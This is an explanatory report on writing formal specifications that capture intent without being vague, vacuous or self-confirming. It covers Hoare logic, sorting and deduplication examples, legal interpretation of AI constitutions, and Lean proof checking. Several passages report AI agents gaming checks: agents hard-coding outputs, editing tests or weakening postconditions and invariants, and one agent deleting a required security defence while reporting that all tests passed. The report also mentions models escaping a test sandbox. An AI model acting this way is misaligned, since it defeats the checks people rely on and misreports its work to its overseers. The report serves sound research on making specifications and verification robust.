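# Turning natural-language concepts into machine-checkable specifications that are neither vague nor self-confirming

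## What a checker certifies and what it cannot

A specification states what a system must do or avoid. Most specifications are ordinary sentences, such as "sort this list", "delete no file without approval" or "do no harm". A specification is formal when a machine can decide or prove whether a system meets it, and the program that does so is a checker. Checkers include test runners, model checkers (which search through the states a system can reach) and proof kernels (small programs that confirm every step of a proof). A checker compares a system only with the formal text, not with the ordinary sentence behind it, so a system can pass while doing something the specification's author never wanted.

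People who work on specifications disagree about what counts as one. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where some participants reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly any software artefact, including code. The participants gave up on a definition and discussed properties of specifications instead. The definition above is the narrower one.

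### From example tests to proofs

C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R. It means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R is true when Q finishes. In Hoare's example, a program divides x by y through repeated subtraction to find a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. Hoare derived it from axioms without any precondition. Yet if y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because P{Q}R covers only runs that finish, a limit Hoare himself pointed out.

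*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) arranges formal specifications on a spectrum of strength. The weakest is the example test, which fixes the right output for one input. For example, a test in the *Insertion Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* requires that 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 be sorted into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. A run-time assertion is a condition that the program checks every time it runs, so it covers any input the program receives, but only once the program has received it. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer can write pre- and postconditions that a verifier proves for all possible inputs. The strongest specifications are written in small special-purpose languages and are complete enough for a compiler to generate the program from them. Lahiri cites 3DGen, a system that has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats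 this way.

Moving along this spectrum increases coverage from one input for a test to all inputs for a proof, but a proof still establishes only whatever the postcondition requires.

### The sorting example

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program with the postcondition "the output is in increasing order". As *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out, a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

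Software Foundations gives a good definition of "sorted" in three clauses: the empty list is sorted, a one-element list is sorted, and a longer list is sorted if its first two elements are in order and everything after the first is sorted. Under this definition, the proof that the bad program's output is sorted takes one step, because the output is always the empty list and the first clause applies.

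The author forgot to ask that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. (Mathematicians call such a list a permutation of the input.) With that clause added, the specification of a sorting program f reads:

For every list l, f(l) is sorted, and every value occurs in f(l) exactly as often as in l.

The empty-list program now fails on the input 3, 1, because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. It fails on every other non-empty list too, because only the empty list is a permutation of the empty list. *List Permutations*, a file in the library of the proof assistant Lean, contains this fact and a theorem that two sorted lists are equal if they are permutations of each other. Any two outputs that the specification allows for the same input are both sorted, and both are permutations of that input and hence of each other, so they are the same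 list. For numbers, the two clauses together therefore allow exactly one output for each input. Neither clause does this alone. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation clause.

The theorem requires an order in which two different items never tie. If the task is to sort customer records by surname, the specification allows two Smiths to appear in either order, which is a fault only if the author cares which comes first.

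Something very close to the textbook case happened when Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write programs with proofs that the programs met given formal specifications. One specification was supposed to mean "sort the list and remove repeats". It required the result to be sorted, and required that a value x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result always meets the second requirement, because "x is in the result" and "x occurs once in the result" are both false for every x. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. Two separate clauses would have ruled this program out, one requiring the result and the input to contain the same values and the other requiring that no value occur twice in the result. The program would also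 have failed the example test in a comment in the same file, which gave the expected answer as 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their source. Human reviewers can also miss weak specifications. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements common to two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists but did not require the result to include every element they shared, so an empty list satisfied it.

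### Faithful, too weak, too strong

Let I be the set of behaviours the author intends, such as all pairs of an input and a correct output, and let S be the set the specification allows. The specification is faithful if S and I are the same. It is too weak if S includes a behaviour outside I, too strong if S omits a behaviour in I, and can be both at once.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest position at which a list drops, where a drop is an element smaller than the one before it. The answer is −1 if the list never drops. Counting positions from 0, the right answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. A specification that accepts −1 for any list is too weak, because it passes a buggy program that never checks position 1 and returns −1 here. A specification that always requires a drop is too strong,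 because it rejects −1 when the list never drops. When Dai and colleagues asked a model for this specification 30 times, 8 answers accepted −1 for any list and only 5 were faithful.

A stricter postcondition shrinks S, but a stricter precondition enlarges it, because the program may then do anything on the inputs that the precondition excludes. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

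The older names for these relations, "sound" and "complete", can mislead because authors use them in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound when it rejects no valid work, while Dai and colleagues call it sound when it accepts no invalid work.

| Relation | Plain term | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| S contains all of I | not too strong | sound | complete |
| I contains all of S | not too weak | complete | sound |

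The common-elements specification is "sound but incomplete" in one vocabulary and "complete but unsound" in the other. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "too weak" and "too strong" instead from here on.

### Only the author can settle it

A machine can compare S with another formal text but not with I, which is in the author's head. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Dai and colleagues make the same point in their definitions, where a solver can prove two formulas equivalent but the set that the request denotes "is known only to the user". Hoare had earlier written that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that proof can help if those intentions "can be described rigorously".

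Formalising the intention a second time and proving that the two versions agree catches slips that occur in only one of them. Software Foundations sets this as an exercise, with one definition of "sorted" that compares neighbouring elements and another that compares any two positions. Princeton University's version of the chapter introduces the exercise by asking how anyone could prove that they have the right specification. Both definitions count the empty list as sorted, and neither requires the output to be a permutation of the input, so a proof that they agree would not have closed the gap in the sorting example. Somebody also still has to judge whether the second version is right.

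A program can pass verification even when its formal contract disagrees with its plain-language description. Amster and colleagues use a collection of 182 small Dafny programs with such disagreements, and all of them pass. This is not a failure rate, because the makers of the collection required every program to pass. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives a better idea of the failure rate. The system looks for programming tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. One AI agent formalises the description, another formalises the tests, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. Biyani and Dvijotham note that the proof does not establish that either formalisation is faithful. A manual audit found that 52 of 60 such machine-checked certificates were faithful.

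Several techniques give the author better evidence to judge by, such as back-translation (translating the formal text back into plain language without seeing the original request) and vacuity tests (checking whether a specification rules anything out), but they all still end with a judgement about what the author meant. The author may also not have meant anything definite. Dai and colleagues assume that the user has a particular reading of an ambiguous request in mind. That is safe enough for "sort these numbers", but for "do no harm" there may be no clear boundary to the set I until someone draws one.

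### Four faults

A specification is built from names, and the thing a name stands for is its referent. "Sorted" can refer to a mathematical definition, "approved suppliers" to a list in a database, and "the door is locked" to the state of an actual door. Grounding means connecting a name to its referent so that a checker can determine what the name applies to. Grounding is hardest when the referent is a latent variable, such as trust. A latent variable is a quantity in someone's model of the world that people infer and never directly observe.

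Four faults recur on the way from ordinary words to a checkable form:

- A specification is vague when its words have more than one reading. Asked to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and another returns 1, 3, 4 (the example is Lahiri's).
- It is drifting when a name stays the same and its referent changes. A rule permits payments only to "approved suppliers", and someone adds a name to the list.
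- It is vacuous when a system satisfies it for a trivial reason. "Every failed login raises an alert" holds for a log with no failed logins in it.
- It is self-confirming when the thing under judgement produces or alters the standard of success. An agent may act only with approval, and the checker looks for approval in a field that the agent fills in.

Vagueness leaves I undecided. Drift changes S after someone has compared it with I. Vacuity and self-confirmation both let faulty work pass.

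### When an AI writes the work and the specification

For most of the history of formal methods, a person wrote the specification, and most of the effort went into the proof. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as language-model agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck moves to turning informal intent into the right formal specification, which models increasingly do too. Participants in a seminar described by Chechik and colleagues worried about bias when the same model produces both the code and the specification. A model that misreads a request can write the misreading into both, and the checker will then find that they agree.

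Optimisation makes matters worse. A careless human programmer is unlikely to answer a sorting request with the empty list, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept has no reason to avoid it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In some runs the agents could call on 222 hidden tests, which drove a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that scored between 148 and 189. In the eleven runs where they used the tests, they scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the demonstration page did some or all of the work itself, while the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. In one such run the researchers replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that does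 nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The tests were correct, since a proper library passes every one, but they were too weak because none of them checked that the page relied on the library. The agent running Claude still kept its library fully in use in four of its six runs with the tests available. The agent running GPT did so in only one of six, and in that run it never used the tests.

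A specification that is too strong rejects correct work. This used to expose the error, because somebody would ask why the work had failed, but agents often don't ask. Biyani and Dvijotham took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in 81% of cases. Typical methods are editing the tests or hard-coding the expected output. In one case, an agent deleted a security defence that the task required it to preserve, and reported that all tests passed.

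An agent that can edit the specification can introduce a fault to exploit instead of searching for an existing one. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against AI models replacing a postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies. *Specula* (2026), a paper on agents that write formal models of existing system code, describes a subtler version. An agent rewarded for matching its model to recorded runs of the real system can weaken the model's invariants, the conditions that must hold in every state, until the runs fit.

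## Choosing one reading of a vague word

Before formalising a word, someone has to decide what it means. Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture can each leave the meaning of ordinary wording unsettled, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

An ambiguous expression has more than one distinct reading. "Back up the files biweekly" can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. Either reading is precise enough to program, and whoever gave the instruction almost certainly meant one of them, so asking that person resolves the ambiguity.

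In the narrow sense philosophers use, an expression is vague if it has borderline cases. "Back up the large files" clearly covers a 50-gigabyte video and excludes a one-line note, but a 20-megabyte presentation is a borderline case. Asking whoever wrote the instruction may not help, because they may never have had a boundary in mind. Someone has to choose one, such as 100 megabytes, and accept that it will be partly arbitrary.

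A word has open texture when people who agree on how it applies to every case they have met so far may still have no answer for one that nobody foresaw. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's 1945 paper *Verifiability*, where he asked what we would say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to statutes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule written with cars in mind forbids vehicles in a park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart thought the lawmakers had not settled this question, because they had never considered it, so whoever applies the rule has to weigh peace in the park against the child's enjoyment and choose.

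Waismann thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, since nobody can list every possible circumstance in advance. Formalising a word can hide the cases its definition didn't anticipate. If a programmer encodes a rule about vehicles by defining "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor, a checker will classify a toy car at once, whether or not the people who wrote the rule would have agreed. A specification can still include a rule for unforeseen cases, such as one that tells the checker to stop and ask a person.

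### Explication and operational definition

Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the name "explication" for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- It is similar to the old concept, so people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- It is exact, with explicit rules for its use.
- It is fruitful, meaning that it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws or theorems.
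- It is simple, as far as the other criteria allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", an everyday word that once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, giving up some similarity to the everyday concept because the remaining animals had much more in common. Carnap held that such a replacement, which he called an explication, is never true or false, only more or less satisfactory. P. F. Strawson objected that it changes the subject, so a person puzzled by the everyday concept gets an answer about something else. This is a practical worry for specifications, because the user asked for the everyday concept.

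The physicist Percy Bridgman had made the more radical proposal, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), that a concept is synonymous with the operations by which people measure it. "Length" then means whatever one gets by laying a measuring rod end to end. This suits a checker, because a procedure always ends in a reading. However, Bridgman accepted that a different procedure defines a different concept, so length measured with rods and length measured with light should strictly have separate names. Nor can anyone object that the procedure measures the concept badly, since an operational definition makes the two identical.

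A railway that promises that few of its trains will be late might explicate "late" by saying that a train is late at a station if it arrives more than five minutes after the timetabled time or never arrives. This definition is exact and simple, fits most everyday use, and lets the railway compare lines and estimate how many connections people miss. The drawback is that a train four minutes behind schedule counts as punctual even when it makes a passenger miss a three-minute connection.

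An operational definition might count a train as late if the sensor at its last station logs it more than five minutes after the timetabled time. A computer can apply this rule to every train immediately. But the rule doesn't count a train as late if it reaches every intermediate stop twenty minutes behind schedule and makes up the time at the end. It also doesn't count a cancelled train, because the sensor never logs it, so the railway could improve its figures by cancelling its slowest trains. If "late" just means whatever the sensor rule counts as late, none of these results are errors. The explication allows someone to say that the sensor rule is too weak, so it's worth writing down even if only the sensor rule ever runs.

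### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

The request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 had two answers because it is ambiguous: 1, 2, 3, 4 keeps one copy of each number, and 1, 3, 4 drops every number that occurs more than once. Lahiri picks the second reading with a postcondition in two clauses:

- Every value in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every value that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

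The output 1, 2, 3, 4 fails the first clause because 2 occurs twice in the input, while 1, 3, 4 satisfies both clauses. The specification is no longer ambiguous, but it is still too weak. It also accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate, and 4, 3, 1, which changes the input order, because the clauses restrict which values appear in the result but not how often or in what order. Adding two clauses, one forbidding repeats in the result and one preserving the order of the input, leaves 1, 3, 4 as the only permitted output.

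Under the other reading, where the program keeps one copy of each number, the specification must also state which copy to keep. Keeping the first copy of 2 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while keeping the last gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Only some users will care about the difference.

All of these programs return 1, 2, 3 on the input 1, 2, 3, so a user's approval of that example doesn't show which reading they want. An example helps identify the intended reading only if plausible programs disagree on its input.

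### Asking where the programs disagree

TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, searches for such inputs. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test the score

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

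where p is the number of programs that pass and f the number that fail. It ignores programs that crash. The score is highest when the test splits the programs evenly, because then either answer from the user eliminates about half of them.

Suppose that six of ten programs keep one copy of each number and four remove every number that appears more than once. The test "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4" passes on four and fails on six, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The test "1, 2, 3 should give 1, 2, 3" passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function has no defined behaviour on that input. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and can then show another test. In a second version, the user types in the correct output instead of judging a proposed one.

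Fakhoury and colleagues tried both versions of TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each participant did three tasks, one with each version and one without TiCoder. In each task, they read a description of a short function and had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with the version that asks whether a test is right. With that version, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer. With the version in which they typed the output, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without TiCoder.

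One of the tasks suggests why typing is harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a faulty test that proposed 3. After a mistake of this kind, TiCoder discards every correct program.

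The jump from 40% to 84% was measured in a favourable set-up. The researchers selected the tests in advance so that each would catch one or two of the faulty programs, which a real session can't guarantee. The functions were short, and participants could not edit the request or the code. They worked from someone else's description and could ask the interviewer to clarify it. The experiment therefore measured how well people recognise a program that fits a stated intention, and it is weaker evidence that TiCoder helps people work out what they want.

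In a larger experiment on standard programming problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the human with a simulated user who always answers correctly. On one set of problems, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. But the highest-scoring test is sometimes unhelpful. For a function that calculates the share of zeros in a list, TiCoder's top choice was a test on the empty list. Of the candidate programs, 8 passed this test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The intended function crashes on the empty list too, so the user answers "undefined", which eliminates none of the programs.

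TiCoder also depends on the model generating programs for both readings. If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, no test distinguishes them, and nothing directs the user to an input on which the two readings differ.

### Readers of an AI constitution

Asking the author works when they are available and the question is about one program. It is less practical for a rule that a model applies across millions of conversations. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. The developers then train the final model on the results. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the judging model has to interpret each principle, and that its interpretation goes into the training along with the principle.

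Interpretations can shift even within one conversation. He and colleagues had GPT-4 play a lift controller bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go out during an epidemic lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. Told that some time had passed, it released them because further confinement risked doing more harm than good. ("Harm" has formal definitions too, with difficulties of their own.)

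To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. Five openly available language models then judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. For yes-or-no verdicts, measured in bits, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

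For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The rate was highest, at 94%, for a rule that every response must explicitly acknowledge people's right to equality, fair treatment and freedom from discrimination. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear whether a reply about spreadsheet formulas, for example, breaks the rule by not mentioning it. He et al. note that constitutional AI includes no explicit check of whether a rule applies to the situation.

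They tried two repairs borrowed from law. One leaves the rule unchanged and tells all the judges how to read it, using twelve strategies, most of them adapted from the canons that American judges use to interpret statutes. Under the "omitted case" canon, for example, judges treat a matter that the text does not cover as not covered. Disagreement usually fell, but by very different amounts. For the equality rule, average entropy dropped from 0.81 to 0.55 when the judges treated any list in the rule as exhaustive, but only to 0.79 when they read the rule narrowly. For a rule about preferring human control, the omitted-case canon raised entropy from 0.64 to 0.67. No canon was best for every rule, so someone would have to choose one for each.

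The other repair rewrites the rule. One language model proposes new wordings, another reads each in the twelve different ways, and the process favours wordings on which the readings agree. The rule that a response "must discourage and oppose torture", slavery and cruelty became a rule that it "must not promote or condone" them. Average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. Under the new wording, a reply on an unrelated topic, such as spreadsheets, clearly complies. But the rewrite also changed what the rule requires, since a response no longer has to object to torture, only to avoid endorsing it.

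He and colleagues asked seven people whether the rewrites had changed the meaning. When the rewriting model worked from prompts alone, a majority judged the meaning substantially unchanged for only one of five rules. When the researchers trained a version on all five rules, with a reward for staying close to the original text, a majority said the same for all five. The reward measures closeness by counting changed characters, so deleting the word "not" would lower it only slightly, even though that can reverse a rule's meaning.

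Agreement between readers also does not show that a rewritten rule is faithful to the original, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Readers would never disagree about a rule that every response satisfies, and some of the rewrites move toward such a rule, for example by prohibiting the promotion of torture, which is rare in ordinary conversations. The readers in these experiments were all language models, and in the rewriting experiment all twelve readings came from a single model. An entropy near zero therefore shows that this model reads the new rule consistently, but people might still disagree about it.

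### A statutory definition of superintelligence

As a further safeguard in human law, American courts can strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if it fails to make clear what it forbids. Clarity is important in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, because offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Critics say the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Del Schlangen makes this argument in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), saying that the sponsors themselves attribute the banned traits to existing systems.

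*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

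The critics are right about the second definition on at least one reading. "Human" could mean a typical adult or the best specialist in each field, and "broad range" and "easily" are vague. Today's leading models already qualify if the comparison is with a typical adult on tasks like translation, exam questions and programming, but not if it is with the best specialist in everything people do with their minds. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), left out "match" and paraphrased the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A system exactly as capable as a person would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under this paraphrase.

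The critics' other argument relies on dangerous behaviour. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the prohibition also covers systems with dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The sponsors justify the bill with recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the ability to carry out such attacks is banned, the sponsors' own evidence shows that existing models have a banned capability. However, the sponsors' summary treats unauthorised cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown separately from the definition of superintelligence, as capabilities whose removal a new agency would supervise. On that account, the developer of such a model would have to remove the capability, and the agency would supervise destruction only for superintelligence.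 The bill's operative clauses would show which account is right, and a paraphrase that swaps "match" for "exceed" is a poor guide to them.

Naming a set of tests and a passing score would make the definition much easier to check. It would also let a developer stop just below the score, and it could miss a dangerous system of a kind nobody considered when choosing the tests. He and colleagues mention two reasons legislators leave wording broad: it adapts to new circumstances, and people who disagree about the details can all vote for it.

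### When leaving things open is useful

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defend openness more generally. They oppose the idea that natural language will replace programming languages, but they also argue that natural language is efficient because it leaves things out. A speaker may be indifferent, as when someone asks for "any reasonable color scheme", or may have requirements and rely on the listener to infer them, as when a client asks for "professional styling". The speaker may also be delegating the choice to someone whose judgement they trust, or may discover a preference only after seeing a result they dislike. A wrong guess does no harm if the speaker is indifferent, but in the other cases it is a failure.

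Their crossover theorem compares the length of two descriptions of a desired output, such as an image or a program. A full formal description costs H + R bits on average, where H is the information needed to single out one exact output and R is the redundancy of the formal language. This cost is the same however much of the detail the user cares about. A description in natural language needs to convey only the σ bits that the task requires. But natural language has to serve for every subject, which makes it inefficient for any particular one, and this adds a translation cost Δ. Its length is therefore at least σ + Δ, and the crossover comes at

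σ* = H + R − Δ

Suppose that H is 100 bits, R is 10 and Δ is 30, so the crossover is at 80. The formal description takes 110 bits. For a loose task that requires 50 bits, the natural-language description takes at least 80 and may well be shorter than the formal one. For a strict task that requires 90 bits, it takes at least 120, so the formal description is shorter. The theorem rules out a shorter natural-language description above the crossover but does not guarantee one below it.

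Wagner and colleagues calculate that specifying an arbitrary 250-by-250-pixel colour image would take at least 300,000 characters of text, about the length of a novel. They expect the crossover from natural to formal language to come earlier in practice when users have to keep correcting a model's wrong guesses, and later when users must first learn the formal language.

The theorem applies less directly to specifications than it may seem, because its formal description is the finished output itself, such as the complete program or every pixel of the image. A postcondition is also formal, but it can leave much open, like the order of the two Smiths in the sorting example. An author can therefore be exact about what matters without settling everything else. The theorem also concerns only length, but a short rule may be worth formalising because misreading it would have serious consequences.

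Wagner and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of language, and the choice can differ for each part of a request. An agent might be told to "pay approved suppliers what we owe them by the due date, and send a courteous note". The amount, the date and the list of suppliers leave little room for judgement, and an error costs money, so these are the parts to formalise. "Courteous" can stay as it is if the author would be happy with any note a competent assistant might write. If the author isn't sure what they want, they will probably learn more from a few sample notes than from a definition. An unforeseen kind of invoice, such as one from a supplier that has just merged with another, should go to a person. Formalising "approved suppliers" also means deciding which list the words refer to, and whether they still refer to the same list after someone edits it.

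## Tying a name to a fixed definition

A rule about paying approved suppliers changes when someone edits the list of those suppliers, even though the rule's wording stays the same. The problem goes deeper in formal languages, because formal definitions consist mostly of other names, which have their own definitions.

### How a definition unfolds

Suppose an accounting program contains two definitions. One sets `grace` to 30, and the other counts an invoice as overdue if it is more than `grace` days past its due date. To expand the definition of "overdue", a checker replaces `grace` with 30, a step called unfolding. It can repeat this step until only the primitives of the language remain. Under these definitions, an invoice 45 days late is overdue. If a colleague changes `grace` to 60, the same invoice is no longer overdue, although nobody has edited the definition of "overdue".

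Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a mathematical example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on how to read claims about computer-checked proofs. Here is a line of Lean code in words:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same line would be correct if the natural numbers started at 1.

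The Riemann hypothesis depends on the same detail in the opposite direction. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics for Lean, defines the hypothesis like this:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

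The condition on n excludes the known "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It excludes −2 because n can be 0. Starting the natural numbers at 1, which repairs the Fermat line, would make this statement false, because the condition would then exclude only −4, −6 and so on, and −2 would be a counterexample.

Both statements are one line long, but others need thousands of lines of supporting definitions. According to Buzzard's Xena post, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relied on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement are in around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions, and thought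 the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

That is decent evidence against one kind of mistake. If the code defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out an entry so broad that it covered extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

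### Copying, pinning and hashing

One way to keep a name's meaning from shifting is to write out its whole definition next to the statement that uses it. Gomes and Kontorovich did much of this for the Riemann hypothesis before Mathlib had its own version. Their definitions, shown in DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization*, start with absolute values and Cauchy sequences (a standard way to construct the real numbers), then cover the real and complex numbers, a relative of the zeta function called eta, and finally the hypothesis. Later edits to someone else's library can't change a definition written out in full, and a reader can follow it from top to bottom.

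But every copied line is another line to check, and far fewer people will read the copy than read a popular library. A private copy also comes without theorems, so a mathematician who wants to use a known fact about the library's zeta function must first prove that it applies to the copy. The copying also has to stop at some point. Gomes and Kontorovich assumed some basic properties of numbers, exponentials and logarithms as axioms, and added a separate file to show that Mathlib can prove them.

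The more common solution is to import the definition from a library and pin the version, for example to Mathlib v4.33.1. This keeps the statement short and lets it rest on definitions that many experts have read. Those definitions stay the same until someone chooses to upgrade. But the project also misses any corrections to the library, and newer versions of other tools may not work with it. When the mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked a proof written for Lean v4.33.1, one of the checkers bundled with v4.36.0 could not read the older core library because it couldn't find a definition called `Decidable.intro` there. Sutherland had to rebuild that checker with the older version of Lean.

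A version number is also just a name, so someone with access to a computer can edit the library files on it without changing the label "v4.33.1".

A hash closes this gap. A hash function H turns any text into a short string of characters, and for a good one it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same result. The programming language Unison uses hashes to identify definitions. Before hashing a definition d, it replaces every name in d with the hash of the thing that it names:

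h(d) = H(d with each name replaced by the hash of its definition)

In the accounting example, changing `grace` from 30 to 60 gives `grace` a new hash. The definition of "overdue" contains the hash of `grace`, so it gets a new hash too, as does everything that uses "overdue". Code written against the old hash keeps using the 30-day rule until its author updates it. Renaming `grace` to `grace_days` changes no hashes, because Unison stores names separately.

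If two definitions have equal hashes, they have the same content, including every definition they depend on, but definitions with different hashes can still mean the same thing. For example, "more than 30 days late" and "at least 31 days late" agree for whole days but have different hashes. Comparing hashes therefore produces false alarms, but it doesn't miss a change as long as the language's primitives stay the same. Correcting a definition also changes the hash of every definition that depends on it, and people then have to decide what to move to the new versions. People still read and type names, so they also depend on the table that links names to hashes.

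### Comparing two statements with comparator

A fixed definition is of little use if a proof can use a different one unnoticed. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that the double blue ticks Lean shows next to a proved theorem mean only that the proof follows from the definitions and axioms in the current file and its imports. If the person who supplied the proof also supplied the imports, the ticks provide little assurance. Lean also lets users define their own notation, so a theorem can look right on screen but mean something else.

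The manual describes stronger checks for proofs whose authors may be trying to mislead, a category in which it includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The strongest is a tool called comparator, which developers at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, built for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. It takes a challenge file and a solution file. The challenge contains the theorem's statement with a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should be. The solution, from someone the user doesn't trust, contains the same theorem with a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes what happens next:

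1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution. The sandbox matters here because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
3. It takes all the definitions that the challenge's statement uses and confirms that the solution has the same ones.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
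5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel, which checks the proof itself. The user can add nanoda, a separate kernel written in the language Rust.

A solution that redefines the natural numbers to start at 1 fails at step 3, even though its theorem looks identical to the one in the challenge. A solution that adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom to "prove" it in one line fails at step 4. A solution that leaves a gap with `sorry` also fails at step 4, because Lean records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The permitted list usually contains three standard axioms: equivalent propositions are equal, related elements become equal when grouped into classes, and one can choose an element from any non-empty type.

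The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, at least one of the kernels is correct, and the user has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, where it could have altered the challenge. Most importantly, the user must control or trust the challenge file and everything it imports. The Lean Language Reference lists human error and misleading presentation in the challenge among the problems that remain after this check.

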